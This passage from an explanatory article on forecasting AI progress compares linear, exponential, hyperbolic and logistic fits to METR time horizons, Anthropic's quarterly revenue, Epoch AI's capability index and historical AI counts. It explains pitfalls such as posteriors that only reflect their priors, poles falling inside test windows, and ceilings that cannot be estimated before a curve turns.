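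The leave-one-out score is also a weak test of the trend here. Leaving out one AI model's result on one task still leaves its other results, which determine its ability quite precisely whatever the trend. Vehtari stresses that the unit left out determines which kind of prediction the score assesses. Leaving out all of an AI model's results would test the trend more directly.

Some findings are firmer. Under the linear trend, horizons double every 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's estimate. The power-law fit somewhat favours superexponential growth and doesn't support growth slower than exponential. But Moss treats the human times as exact, so all the intervals are too narrow. In January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

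Moss also argued that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because very hard tasks lower the success rate on a random task of a given length. METR staff disputed this. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, including the hard ones, so the slope already reflects their effect. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of average difficulty. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The dispute is mostly about the level of the curve. It affects Moss's dates by roughly one to two years but doesn't make any trend fit better.

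### Whether to include the older models

Moss's main analysis used only version 1.1 of METR's data. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the earlier data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the trends would probably fit those data badly. He guessed that a linear trend and a power law slightly steeper than linear would fit best over the whole period.

Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data. The leave-one-out scores moved to within about 3 points of each other, but the data showed a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth trend fit well. Moss still prefers the shorter series for forecasting because the old models predate the kink.

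Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted two straight lines joined at a break in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit also combined this fit with a single straight line, choosing the weights that gave the best leave-one-out predictions. The two-line fit received 64 percent of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

If progress was exponential before 2024 and a faster exponential afterwards, there is no pole, but a smooth curve through the whole series still has to bend upwards on a log scale. Fitting a hyperbola would misrepresent this single change in growth rate as continuing acceleration and give a false date for divergence. Leaving out the older models would avoid this error, but if progress had been accelerating all along, it would also remove much of the evidence for that.

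### When the prior supplies the date

Moss also fitted a model with a divergence date, using Bayesian analysis. In this method, the analyst gives each possible date a probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which measures how well that date explains the data. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the posterior. In Moss's fit, the posterior for the divergence date barely differed from the prior.

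Suppose a prior divides the possible dates into three periods. In the third column of the table, the periods have relative likelihoods of 1, 1.05 and 0.98, so they explain the data almost equally well. In the fourth column, the relative likelihoods are 0.02, 0.5 and 1.

| Divergence date | Prior | Posterior, uninformative data | Posterior, informative data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
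| 2030 to 2035 | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| After 2035 | 30% | 29% | 59% |

Moss's result resembles the third column. Someone could report its middle date and 95 percent interval as findings, but both would only reflect the assumptions. A prior centred on 2045 would have given a posterior centred near 2045. Moss says that AI coding tools chose the priors and that the priors seemed reasonable, but did not test how much the results depended on them.

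The calculation, like Pedersen's fit, assumes that there is a pole, so an unchanged posterior is not evidence against one. The result also applies only to dates that had more than a negligible prior probability. METR's data could rule out a pole a few days after the last observation without changing the posterior, if the prior had already given that date almost no probability.

The same weakness appears as a flat profile in a least-squares fit, where it is easier to see because no prior gives the range a finite width. In a Bayesian fit, the simplest check is to plot the prior and posterior for t0 on the same chart, then repeat the fit with a prior centred ten years later. If the estimated date also moves by about ten years, the estimate came from the prior.

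## Comparing curves on data they have not seen

People usually fit growth curves to forecast, so the most direct test is to hide the latest data, fit the curves to the rest and see which one comes closest to the hidden data. An expanding-window test repeats this for a series of past dates, each time fitting the curves only to data up to that date.

1. Choose a first training set that is long enough to determine every constant in the most flexible curve.
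2. Fit each candidate curve to the training set.
3. Forecast the later observations, up to a chosen horizon.
4. Record how far each forecast missed.
5. Add the next observation to the training set and return to step 2.

Criteria such as AICc estimate a curve's error on new data from the data used to fit it. The expanding window measures that error directly, but a short series allows very few forecasts.

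### Seven quarters of revenue

Anthropic's quarterly revenue series is short enough to test by hand. Revenue is a rough measure of adoption, since it depends on prices as well as use.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% |
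| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as quoted in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reports revenue for the second quarter of 2025, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026) reports it for the third. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half revenue of $1,163 million, reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, leaves $376 million for the first quarter. Subtracting Sacra's nine-month total from its full-year total leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter. This fourth-quarter figure agrees with the 132 percent growth in early 2026 reported in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*.

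Ordinary cross-validation removes observations at random, so it mostly tests interpolation rather than forecasting, as leaving out one point at a time does. If an analyst splits 20 observations at random into five groups and predicts each group from the other four, on average only about 1.2 of the 20 predictions are for a date later than all the training data. The others hardly require a growth curve. For example, the geometric mean of the quarters before and after the first quarter of 2026 is $4.86 billion, within 3 percent of that quarter's true figure. Over the five quarters that have two neighbours, this method's typical error is about 18 percent.

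None of the curves below forecasts that well. Each forecast uses all quarters before the one in its column, so the training set grows from four quarters to six. The line and the quadratic minimise squared errors in dollars, while the exponential and the hyperbola (with q = 1 and no offset) minimise squared errors in the logarithm of revenue. The calculation treats each quarter's revenue as the value at the middle of the quarter.

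| Forecast ($ billion) | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Typical miss, $ billion | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | – | – |
| Same revenue as last quarter | 2.04 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 5.3 | 2.10 |
| Same growth as last quarter | 3.01 | 10.97 | 28.22 | 6.6 | 1.48 |
| Line | 2.54 | 4.85 | 10.32 | 5.6 | 1.97 |
| Quadratic | 2.85 | 7.16 | 17.06 | 2.8 | 1.49 |
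| Exponential | 3.91 | 8.00 | 18.66 | 2.3 | 1.28 |
| Hyperbola | past its pole | past its pole | past its pole | – | – |

The typical miss is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The exponential has the lowest RMSE on both scales.

### Choosing the benchmark, the error scale and the horizon

The two rows without a fitted curve are benchmark forecasts, which show whether fitting a curve improved the forecast. In dollars, the line's RMSE of 5.6 was slightly worse than that of assuming revenue would not change. For a growing series, repeating the latest growth rate is usually the harder benchmark to beat, but here one bad quarter made it inaccurate.

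That bad quarter also shows why the error scale matters. Repeating the last growth rate scores worst when errors are measured in dollars, but nearly ties with the quadratic when they are measured as factors. Its $11.3 billion miss in the third quarter of 2026 makes up 97 percent of its squared dollar error. As in fitting, factors are usually the better choice, although someone who has to buy computing capacity in advance might care more about dollars.

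The forecast also depends on the scale used for fitting. An exponential fitted to the first six quarters in raw dollars predicts about $26 billion for the third quarter of 2026, while the one fitted to logarithms predicts $18.7 billion. The gap between these two exponential forecasts is larger than the gap between the exponential and the quadratic in the table.

The forecast horizon should match how the forecast will be used. Most curves agree at short horizons, so their ranking depends largely on noise. They differ more at long horizons, but fewer tests are possible. With a first training set of four quarters, this series allows three forecasts one quarter ahead and only one forecast three quarters ahead. Forecasts at longer horizons also overlap, so a single surprising quarter can make several of them inaccurate.

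### When the pole falls inside the test

All three hyperbolas diverged by the middle of the quarter they were supposed to forecast. The first hyperbola's pole fell in early February 2026, the second's in early April and the third's in mid-June, so each new quarter of data moved the date about two months later.

Beyond the pole, the formula A/(t0 − t) gives negative numbers, here about −17, −5 and −5 billion dollars, and a computer program may not flag them as errors. A program that scores errors in dollars will treat them as ordinary forecasts. One that scores errors in logarithms will get undefined values, and if it drops missing values by default, it will delete the forecasts that failed worst.

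Counting the error as infinite is more honest, but then a single failure makes the average infinite and hides how the curve did elsewhere. The analyst can report the number of failures separately (here, three out of three) and compare the curves by their median error. Another option is to cap every curve's error at the same level, such as a factor of ten, but the analyst has to choose the cap before seeing the results. If the forecast is a probability distribution, the usual score is the logarithm of the probability density it gives to the actual value. A hyperbola that allows for a late pole can then get some credit.

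A search may reasonably exclude any t0 earlier than the last training observation, because anyone making the forecast would have known that the series was still finite at that point. Excluding dates inside the test period is cheating, because it uses the later data to improve the curve's forecast. A straight line fitted to 1/y would have needed the same restriction. In the second and third windows, that method puts t0 before the last training observation, because the smallest early revenues have the largest reciprocals.

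These results count against a hyperbola with q = 1, but a hyperbola with a large q would have forecast almost the same values as the exponential.

### What one more quarter can show

The third quarter of 2026 alone makes the quadratic look more accurate than it was over all three quarters. It missed by 0.6 percent, or $0.1 billion, in that quarter, after being 40 percent and 38 percent too low in the two before. Sacra also reports Anthropic's own estimate that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $0.6 billion since the previous quarter, six times the size of the third-quarter miss.

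The result also depends on when the training data begin. If they begin in the third quarter of 2025, the line predicts $13.2 billion, the quadratic $20.9 billion and the exponential $21.4 billion. The line now has the smallest error in dollars, and the quadratic has the smallest error as a ratio. The hyperbola still fails, with the 1/y plot putting its pole in June 2026. One test point is enough to rule out a forecast that is far off, but not to rank forecasts that miss by similar amounts.

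It also cannot establish that growth is ending. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* gives two possible explanations for the slower third quarter: revenue is still growing exponentially, or demand for Anthropic's products is approaching saturation. The series slowed like this in the fourth quarter of 2025, when growth fell to 48 percent, but revenue then rose almost sixfold over the next two quarters.

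The next result should be more informative because the forecasts are farther apart. Refitted to all seven quarters, the line predicts $16 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, the quadratic $25 billion and the exponential $34 billion. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, or $20 billion a quarter. If that pace holds, the exponential's error will be its largest so far.

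### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI ran a much larger expanding-window test in April 2026, to find out whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend the series back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, version 1.1;
- an index combining results from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

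For the last two, Epoch AI used item response theory to put the models on a common scale, as Moss did with METR's tasks. The WeirdML index also corrects for lucky guesses and for questions where a perfect score is impossible.

Epoch AI then prepared each series in four ways.

| Version of the data | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Records | Models that beat every earlier release |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
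| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated every day until a new record |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, read off every day |

The daily versions prevent a period with many releases from counting more than a quiet one. Interpolation also replaces sudden steps with gradual progress. But the interpolated values between two records depend on the later one, so if the training window in a forecasting test ends between them, its last values already contain some information about the future.

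The comparison covers eight curves, listed roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth. In each equation, y is the metric and t is the number of years since the series began.

| Curve | Equation | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | None |
| Reasoning split | a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | None |
| Piecewise line | A line that may change slope at one date | BIC decides whether there is a break |
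| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + k·ln t) | k cannot be negative |
| Quadratic | a + bt + dt² | d cannot be negative |
| Power law | a + b(t + s)^p | p above 1, s above 0 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(kt) | k above 0 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | t0 above 0 |

The restrictions let the smooth curves accelerate but not bend downwards. Only the two curves made of separate lines can describe a slowdown, and none of the eight has a ceiling. So the test can compare steady progress with several kinds of acceleration, but it is unlikely to identify a plateau.

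The first training windows ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Each curve therefore had at least four or five data points to fit. Epoch AI fitted the curves by least squares, forecast all later observations, added one observation to the training window and repeated. It calculated the RMSE for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.

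Epoch AI scored the first two versions of the data both by release and by day, which makes six rankings for each metric and 24 altogether. Across five horizons there are 120, and an analyst could find some support in them for almost any curve. Choosing six months as the main horizon in advance, as Epoch AI did, was therefore a sensible precaution.

These rankings are far from independent. Fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the report's publication, so the many overlapping windows on the ECI mostly test the curves against the same few events.

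Epoch AI checked how firm each ranking was by removing one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of the data in the daily versions, and seeing whether another curve overtook the winner. Any curve that did so in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. With 20 or fewer observations, one such trial is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

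### What Epoch AI found

The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split did best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

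On individual metrics, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is stronger evidence for a change of pace than for any particular equation.

A single line was best for WeirdML. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not recently focused on these conditions in training. WeirdML also has only a short record from before reasoning models.

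All three accelerating metrics mostly measure programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. It also notes that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. The split therefore shows when progress accelerated but does not isolate the cause.

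The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so nobody could have fitted their line in June of that year, and few people would have thought to include it. An expanding window excludes later observations from the fit, but the analyst still chooses which curves to try using knowledge gained later. The piecewise line is fairer in this respect because its break is estimated from the data.

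Revised data can cause a similar problem. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new scores arrive. GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro in the dataset from around the end of 2025, but is slightly above it in the September 2026 dataset. A strict test would fit each window to the scores as they stood at the time, but this requires saved copies of the old datasets.

### A change of slope that looks like a hyperbola

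Suppose an index starts at 0 and gains 6 points a year for two years, until a single improvement in training methods permanently raises the rate to 14 points a year. Its values at years 0, 2 and 4 are 0, 12 and 40. The second increment is 28/12 = 2.33 times the first, so the formula for three equally spaced points gives a pole at year 7.

| Year | Index with one change of slope | Hyperbola 210/(7 − t) − 30 |
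|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 26 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 54 | 75 |
| 6 | 68 | 180 |
| 7 | 82 | infinite |

During the first four years, the curves are never more than 3.5 points apart, but a year later they differ by 21 points. Individual ECI scores are often uncertain by about 3 points either way, so data from the first four years might not distinguish the curves.

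The fitted date, t0, also shifts as new data arrive. Refitting the hyperbola at year 6 to years 0, 3 and 6, where the index is 0, 26 and 68, puts the pole at year 15.75, almost nine years later than before. If the index really followed a hyperbola, new data would move t0 sometimes earlier and sometimes later, with no steady drift. A t0 that keeps moving later suggests that the acceleration has stopped, so it is worth recording t0 for every window along with the forecast errors.

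Epoch AI's September 2026 scores allow a small test on real data. Fourteen models set a new ECI record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Four more did so in the first half of 2026, the last being Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June. The next table shows how well curves fitted to the first fourteen predict the last four.

| Curve | RSS on the 14 earlier records | Forecast for Claude Fable 5 | RMSE on the 4 later records |
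|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 151 | 159.5 | 2.7 |
| Quadratic | 75 | 167.6 | 3.6 |
| Hyperbola, with offset | 96 | 168.2 | 3.8 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 14 | 160.7 | 1.8 |

The quadratic has half the single line's RSS, and its AICc is almost 6 points lower, yet it forecasts worse. Both the quadratic and the hyperbola, whose pole is in 2029, extrapolated the 2024 break as permanent acceleration and overshot all four new records. Separate lines fit and forecast best, although they benefit from hindsight, and four successive records from one cut-off date are only weak evidence. Their forecasts were too low for three records and almost exact for the other, so the check doesn't rule out some further acceleration.

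Epoch AI had already found the break by another method. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of slope in 17 record scores and got the best fit with 8 April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The broken line's AIC was 5.2 lower than a single line's, and its BIC was 3.4 lower. But resampling the data gave wide 90 percent intervals, from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the increase in pace. Epoch AI compared the broken line only with a straight one and left smooth exponential growth for later, so the analysis could not distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

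*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, also placed the break in April 2024. It found a 1.95-fold increase in pace, just short of its twofold threshold for detecting acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) likewise attributed recent gains to a separate wave of reasoning improvements, but evaluated its curves by their errors on the data used to fit them.

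### The September update

In its September update, Epoch AI kept the two lines. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Epoch AI also published forecasts with 90 percent intervals. For a model that sets a new record on 19 November 2026, it forecast a score of about 168.3, with an interval from 164.7 to 174.4.

To get this interval, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around it. The interval does not account for the chance that a straight line is the wrong curve. The quadratic from the last table gives 179 for the same day, and the hyperbola gives about 183. A new record near 168 would count heavily against both, while one near 180 would be strong evidence that the pace is still increasing.

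The forecasts apply only to models that set records, so a stall is easy to miss. No model in the dataset beat Claude Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 September. By late August the line had risen to 165.0, while the best score was still 162.5. Testing the forecasts against the best score to date, checked daily, would count this growing shortfall, which a test on only record-setting models omits.

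## Sigmoidal curves and whether data can reveal a ceiling

None of the eight curves in Epoch AI's test had a ceiling. The standard curve with one is the logistic, which solves the equation

dy/dt = g·y·(1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling and g is the growth rate while y is still tiny. The solution is

y = L/(1 + e^(−g(t − tm)))

where tm is the inflection point. On that date y is exactly half of L and is rising faster than it ever will again.

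Dividing the first equation by y gives the growth rate, g(1 − y/L). At 10 percent of the ceiling, the logistic's growth rate is therefore only 10 percent below that of an exponential. If the two curves started out together in the distant past, the logistic's level is also below the exponential's by the fraction y/L, so it is 10 percent lower at that point and half as high at the inflection.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error bars on time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. One model's horizon may therefore look consistent with an exponential until the logistic is halfway to its ceiling, where it is half the exponential's value. A long series of models can reveal the slowdown sooner, but still late. Going from 10 percent of the ceiling to the inflection takes 3.2 doubling times, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

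### Estimating a ceiling from three points

Three equally spaced values, y1, y2 and y3, determine a logistic curve exactly, and its ceiling is

L = y2·(y1·y2 + y2·y3 − 2·y1·y3) / (y2² − y1·y3)

An example curve with a ceiling of 100 passes through 1.22, 3.57, 10, 25, 50 and 75 at equal intervals. The table shows the ceiling the formula gives for three stretches of this curve when the last value in each is wrong by 10 percent.

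| Values used | Ceiling, last value 10% lower | Ceiling, correct values | Ceiling, last value 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22, 3.57, 10 | 29 | 100 | none |
| 10, 25, 50 | 68 | 100 | 175 |
| 25, 50, 75 | 77 | 100 | 143 |

In the first row, rounding 1.22 and 3.57 to 1.2 and 3.6 lowers the computed ceiling from 100 to 61. The formula is this sensitive because its denominator, y2² − y1·y3, is zero for an exponential, and an early logistic is almost an exponential. The denominator is therefore close to zero and mostly noise.

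*Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks* (Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, 2022) uses nearly the same quantity, y2/y3 − y1/y2, to measure how predictable an epidemic is. The quantity is zero for exponential growth and positive when growth is slowing. The paper concludes that accurate long-term predictions are possible only after new infections have peaked. Its models keep infection rates constant, which makes prediction easier than in a real epidemic, where people change their behaviour.

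The best-known rule of thumb comes from simulations by Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) summarises some 35,000 fits to artificial data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence level for the same rule as 95 percent.

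The rule is hard to use on a series that is still growing, because you have to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. The fitted ceiling can't settle this, since it may be wrong. Modis warns that fitting programs tend to choose a ceiling that is too low, and that noisy data make this worse. The first row of the table suggests one reason, which is that an analyst who discards failed fits will be left mostly with low ceilings. In that row, any last value below 10 gives a ceiling that is too low, and any value above about 10.5 gives no ceiling.

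To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. A forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates made this way was still 18 percent too low ten years later. Modis says the error was within the expected range, which is fair, but the forecast was that far off even with data covering much of a century.

### Epidemics that might or might not turn

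Epidemiologists face the same problem with far better data than anyone has on AI. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) fitted a model of COVID-19 in Spain to daily cases up to 29 March 2020. Growth was already slowing because Spain had closed its schools on 11 March and gone into lockdown three days later. In the model, some people stay at home and others continue to mix, so a lockdown can either stop the epidemic or only slow its exponential growth, and the curve bends in both cases.

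The model fitted the data well and gave a 26 percent chance that cases would peak under the existing measures. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had imposed a stricter lockdown on 30 March, so this was not a clean test of the forecast. Even with data from after the peak, the date when cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months. When Castro and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with no noise, the predictions still spread widely, and more data did not always narrow the spread.

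A logistic curve would have hidden all this, because it always levels off. Castro and colleagues point out in the preprint *Predictability* that logistic and similar curves cannot represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Fitting a logistic to a slowing AI series likewise assumes that progress will level off. The fit may estimate when the plateau will come, but it can't test whether there will be one, just as fitting a hyperbola can't test whether there is a pole.

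*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* retrospectively fitted S-curves to the data available on each day of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, and could detect the three turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. One day after the last turning point, it estimated the size of the second wave at 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. The estimate rose to 271 four days later and settled by early June at about 249, just outside the first interval.

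Information from outside the series can help estimate a ceiling sooner. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika epidemic settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing the turning point close to its true date made the estimated size settle sooner.

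### A sigmoid for METR's time horizons

METR has declined to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons. It says it sees no sign of a slowdown, and that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani dated 9 February 2026, does fit a logistic to METR's horizons. It uses 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and minimises squared errors in the raw horizons. The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

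The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so this date gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks used for the fit. The curve's total squared error is so small that the curve must be within about 20 minutes of every model's measured horizon. Its ceiling is therefore at most about five hours, and more likely three to four. The next table compares this ceiling with METR's later results. METR measured the last two models on its newer task set, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, so the last column divides those two models' horizons by 1.55.

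| Model | METR's estimate | 95 percent interval | Rough equivalent on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 10 hours |

Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon is above the likely ceiling, but the interval reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* is too wide for this to be strong evidence. METR published this result in December, seven weeks before the preprint, but the fit did not include it. Opus 4.6 is well above the ceiling, though someone determined to defend the curve could still use the lowest alternative estimate in Barry's METR note, which is 5 hours 20 minutes, or about 3.4 hours on the original tasks.

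Mythos Preview is much harder to reconcile with the plateau. Even the lower end of its interval converts to about 5.5 hours, which is above the highest ceiling the fit allows. So the plateau prediction had failed by the spring of 2026, within a few months of the preprint.

The same preprint has a second model that allows for more growth. It treats a time horizon as the product of two parts:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

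The base part represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. If the effects of several technologies multiply in this way and the technologies take off at different times, the total can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off.

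This version stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about seven hours by that date. By then the reasoning part is past its halfway point and can at most about double, so the plateau should be at roughly 14 hours. Faisal reports that recent models can finish tasks about a working week long, which suggests that this ceiling has also been exceeded, though the evidence is less conclusive because METR changed the tasks again.

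### The errors that favoured the sigmoid

Ge, Bastani and Bastani compared five curves by their mean squared error on the data used to fit them. The errors appear to be in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Raw horizons | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | Results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
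| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but as in Valentin2026's comparison, the best-scoring curve is the only one fitted to minimise this error. The preprint acknowledges this, calls the comparison unfair and notes that its models have more parameters than METR's.

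The refitted exponential in gjm's *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, an earlier fit covering models up to GPT-5, suggests what a fair comparison would look like. Its total squared error was 385 square minutes (0.107 square hours), compared with about 410 square minutes for the sigmoid over its 15 models. The two data sets may differ slightly, but the exponential apparently did about as well as the sigmoid until August 2025. The evidence for an inflection would then come mostly from one later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 came out within days of that model, and its horizon was well above what gjm's exponential predicted.

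Moss's saturating trend and gjm's S-shaped curve also fitted their data well, so the good fit is not surprising. The preprint says that it is not a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that its purpose is to show how fragile such forecasts are. It does show this, partly because its own forecast is fragile too. The later conference version has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the data do not justify.

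### Adding S-curves together

If one S-curve levels off too soon, a modeller can add another. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology. Their main data series, with 60 points, is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Based on the history of the field, they used three waves for the total and two for systems from industry.

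| Curve | AIC | Average percentage error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 168.55 | 3.4% | 0.9996 |
| Log-periodic power law | 168.88 | 15.4% | 0.9995 |
| One logistic | 371.08 | 49.8% | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 443.68 | 34.7% | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 467.94 | 121.9% | 0.9231 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that AI develops in logistic waves and that a singularity will not come soon. But their three waves beat the log-periodic power law, Sornette's bubble formula, by only 0.33 points, so by this criterion a curve that levels off and a curve with a finite-time singularity explain the data equally well. The waves also need nine or ten constants, compared with the bubble formula's seven, so AICc would probably rank the bubble formula higher.

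The waves have a much lower percentage error, mainly because they follow the small counts of the early decades more closely. This closer fit is good evidence that AI has had booms and lulls, but much weaker evidence about the future, because the forecast depends almost entirely on the third wave.

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added by the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
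| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

According to this fit, AI developed fastest around 2024, and the present wave will fade between about 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. But the third wave had reached only 42 percent of its fitted ceiling when the data ended, so it does not meet Modis's condition. The published 95 percent band does not help, because it was calculated with a formula for straight-line regression that leaves out the uncertainty in the ceiling.

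Jin and colleagues checked the result on cumulative arXiv papers about AI from 2008 to 2023. A single logistic fit put the midpoint in late 2024 and the ceiling at about 389,000 papers. This curve predicts about 2,600 new papers a month at its midpoint and 2,400 a month by September 2026. Total arXiv submissions roughly doubled over those two years, so the forecast would be right only if AI papers had fallen from 13 to 6 percent of the total, which is very unlikely.

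### Whether the waves predict the next one

In 2000, the fitted three-wave curve is at about 66 systems, and the third wave accounts for only 6 of them. Someone who knew the first two waves perfectly, but not the third, would have forecast 78 systems for 2023. The full curve gives about 770, roughly ten times as many.

More careful fitting would not have fixed this. Each wave has its own height, width and midpoint, and the data cannot determine these for a wave that has not started, so the fitting program can only leave it out. A sum of S-curves therefore predicts a plateau after the last visible wave, whatever the data. The same problem occurred in the Toronto outbreak, where the S-curve method needed five days of rising cases to detect the second wave.

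One could instead look for a pattern in the waves. Modis's rule is that a new S-curve should replace an old one when the old one is about 90 percent complete and the new one 3 percent. In the fit by Jin and colleagues, the second wave reaches 90 percent in 2009, and the third reaches 3 percent in the same year. The changeover from the first wave to the second misses the rule by about six years. Under the rule, the next wave would reach 3 percent in about 2034.

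That is an interesting coincidence, but two changeovers are very little evidence, and fitting overlapping waves may itself produce such patterns. Applying the rule also requires knowing the current wave's ceiling, and the rule does not predict the height of the next wave. The second wave was about four times as high as the first, and the third was 26 times as high as the second.

The gaps between the midpoints shrink from 36 years to 31. If each later gap shrank in the same proportion, infinitely many waves would occur before about 2228, and if the waves also kept getting higher, their total would diverge then. This date isn't a credible forecast, but the extrapolation shows that a series can consist entirely of S-curves and still have a pole.

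### What has levelled off

When a series does flatten, the curve alone can't show why. Three explanations call for very different forecasts.

| What has levelled off | Other signs to look for | What the series does next |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Models that differ clearly on harder tests get similar scores | Rises again on harder questions |
| One technique | Its gains shrink on many tests, including hard ones | Slows to the pace of other improvements, until a new technique arrives |
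| Capability | Hard tests in many fields flatten, whatever developers try | Stays flat |

As with MMLU, scores on a test flatten near the maximum even if ability rises steadily. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln[y/(L − y)] = g(t − tm)

For a score out of 100, the left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A score therefore follows a logistic curve towards 100 percent exactly when its log-odds rise in a straight line.

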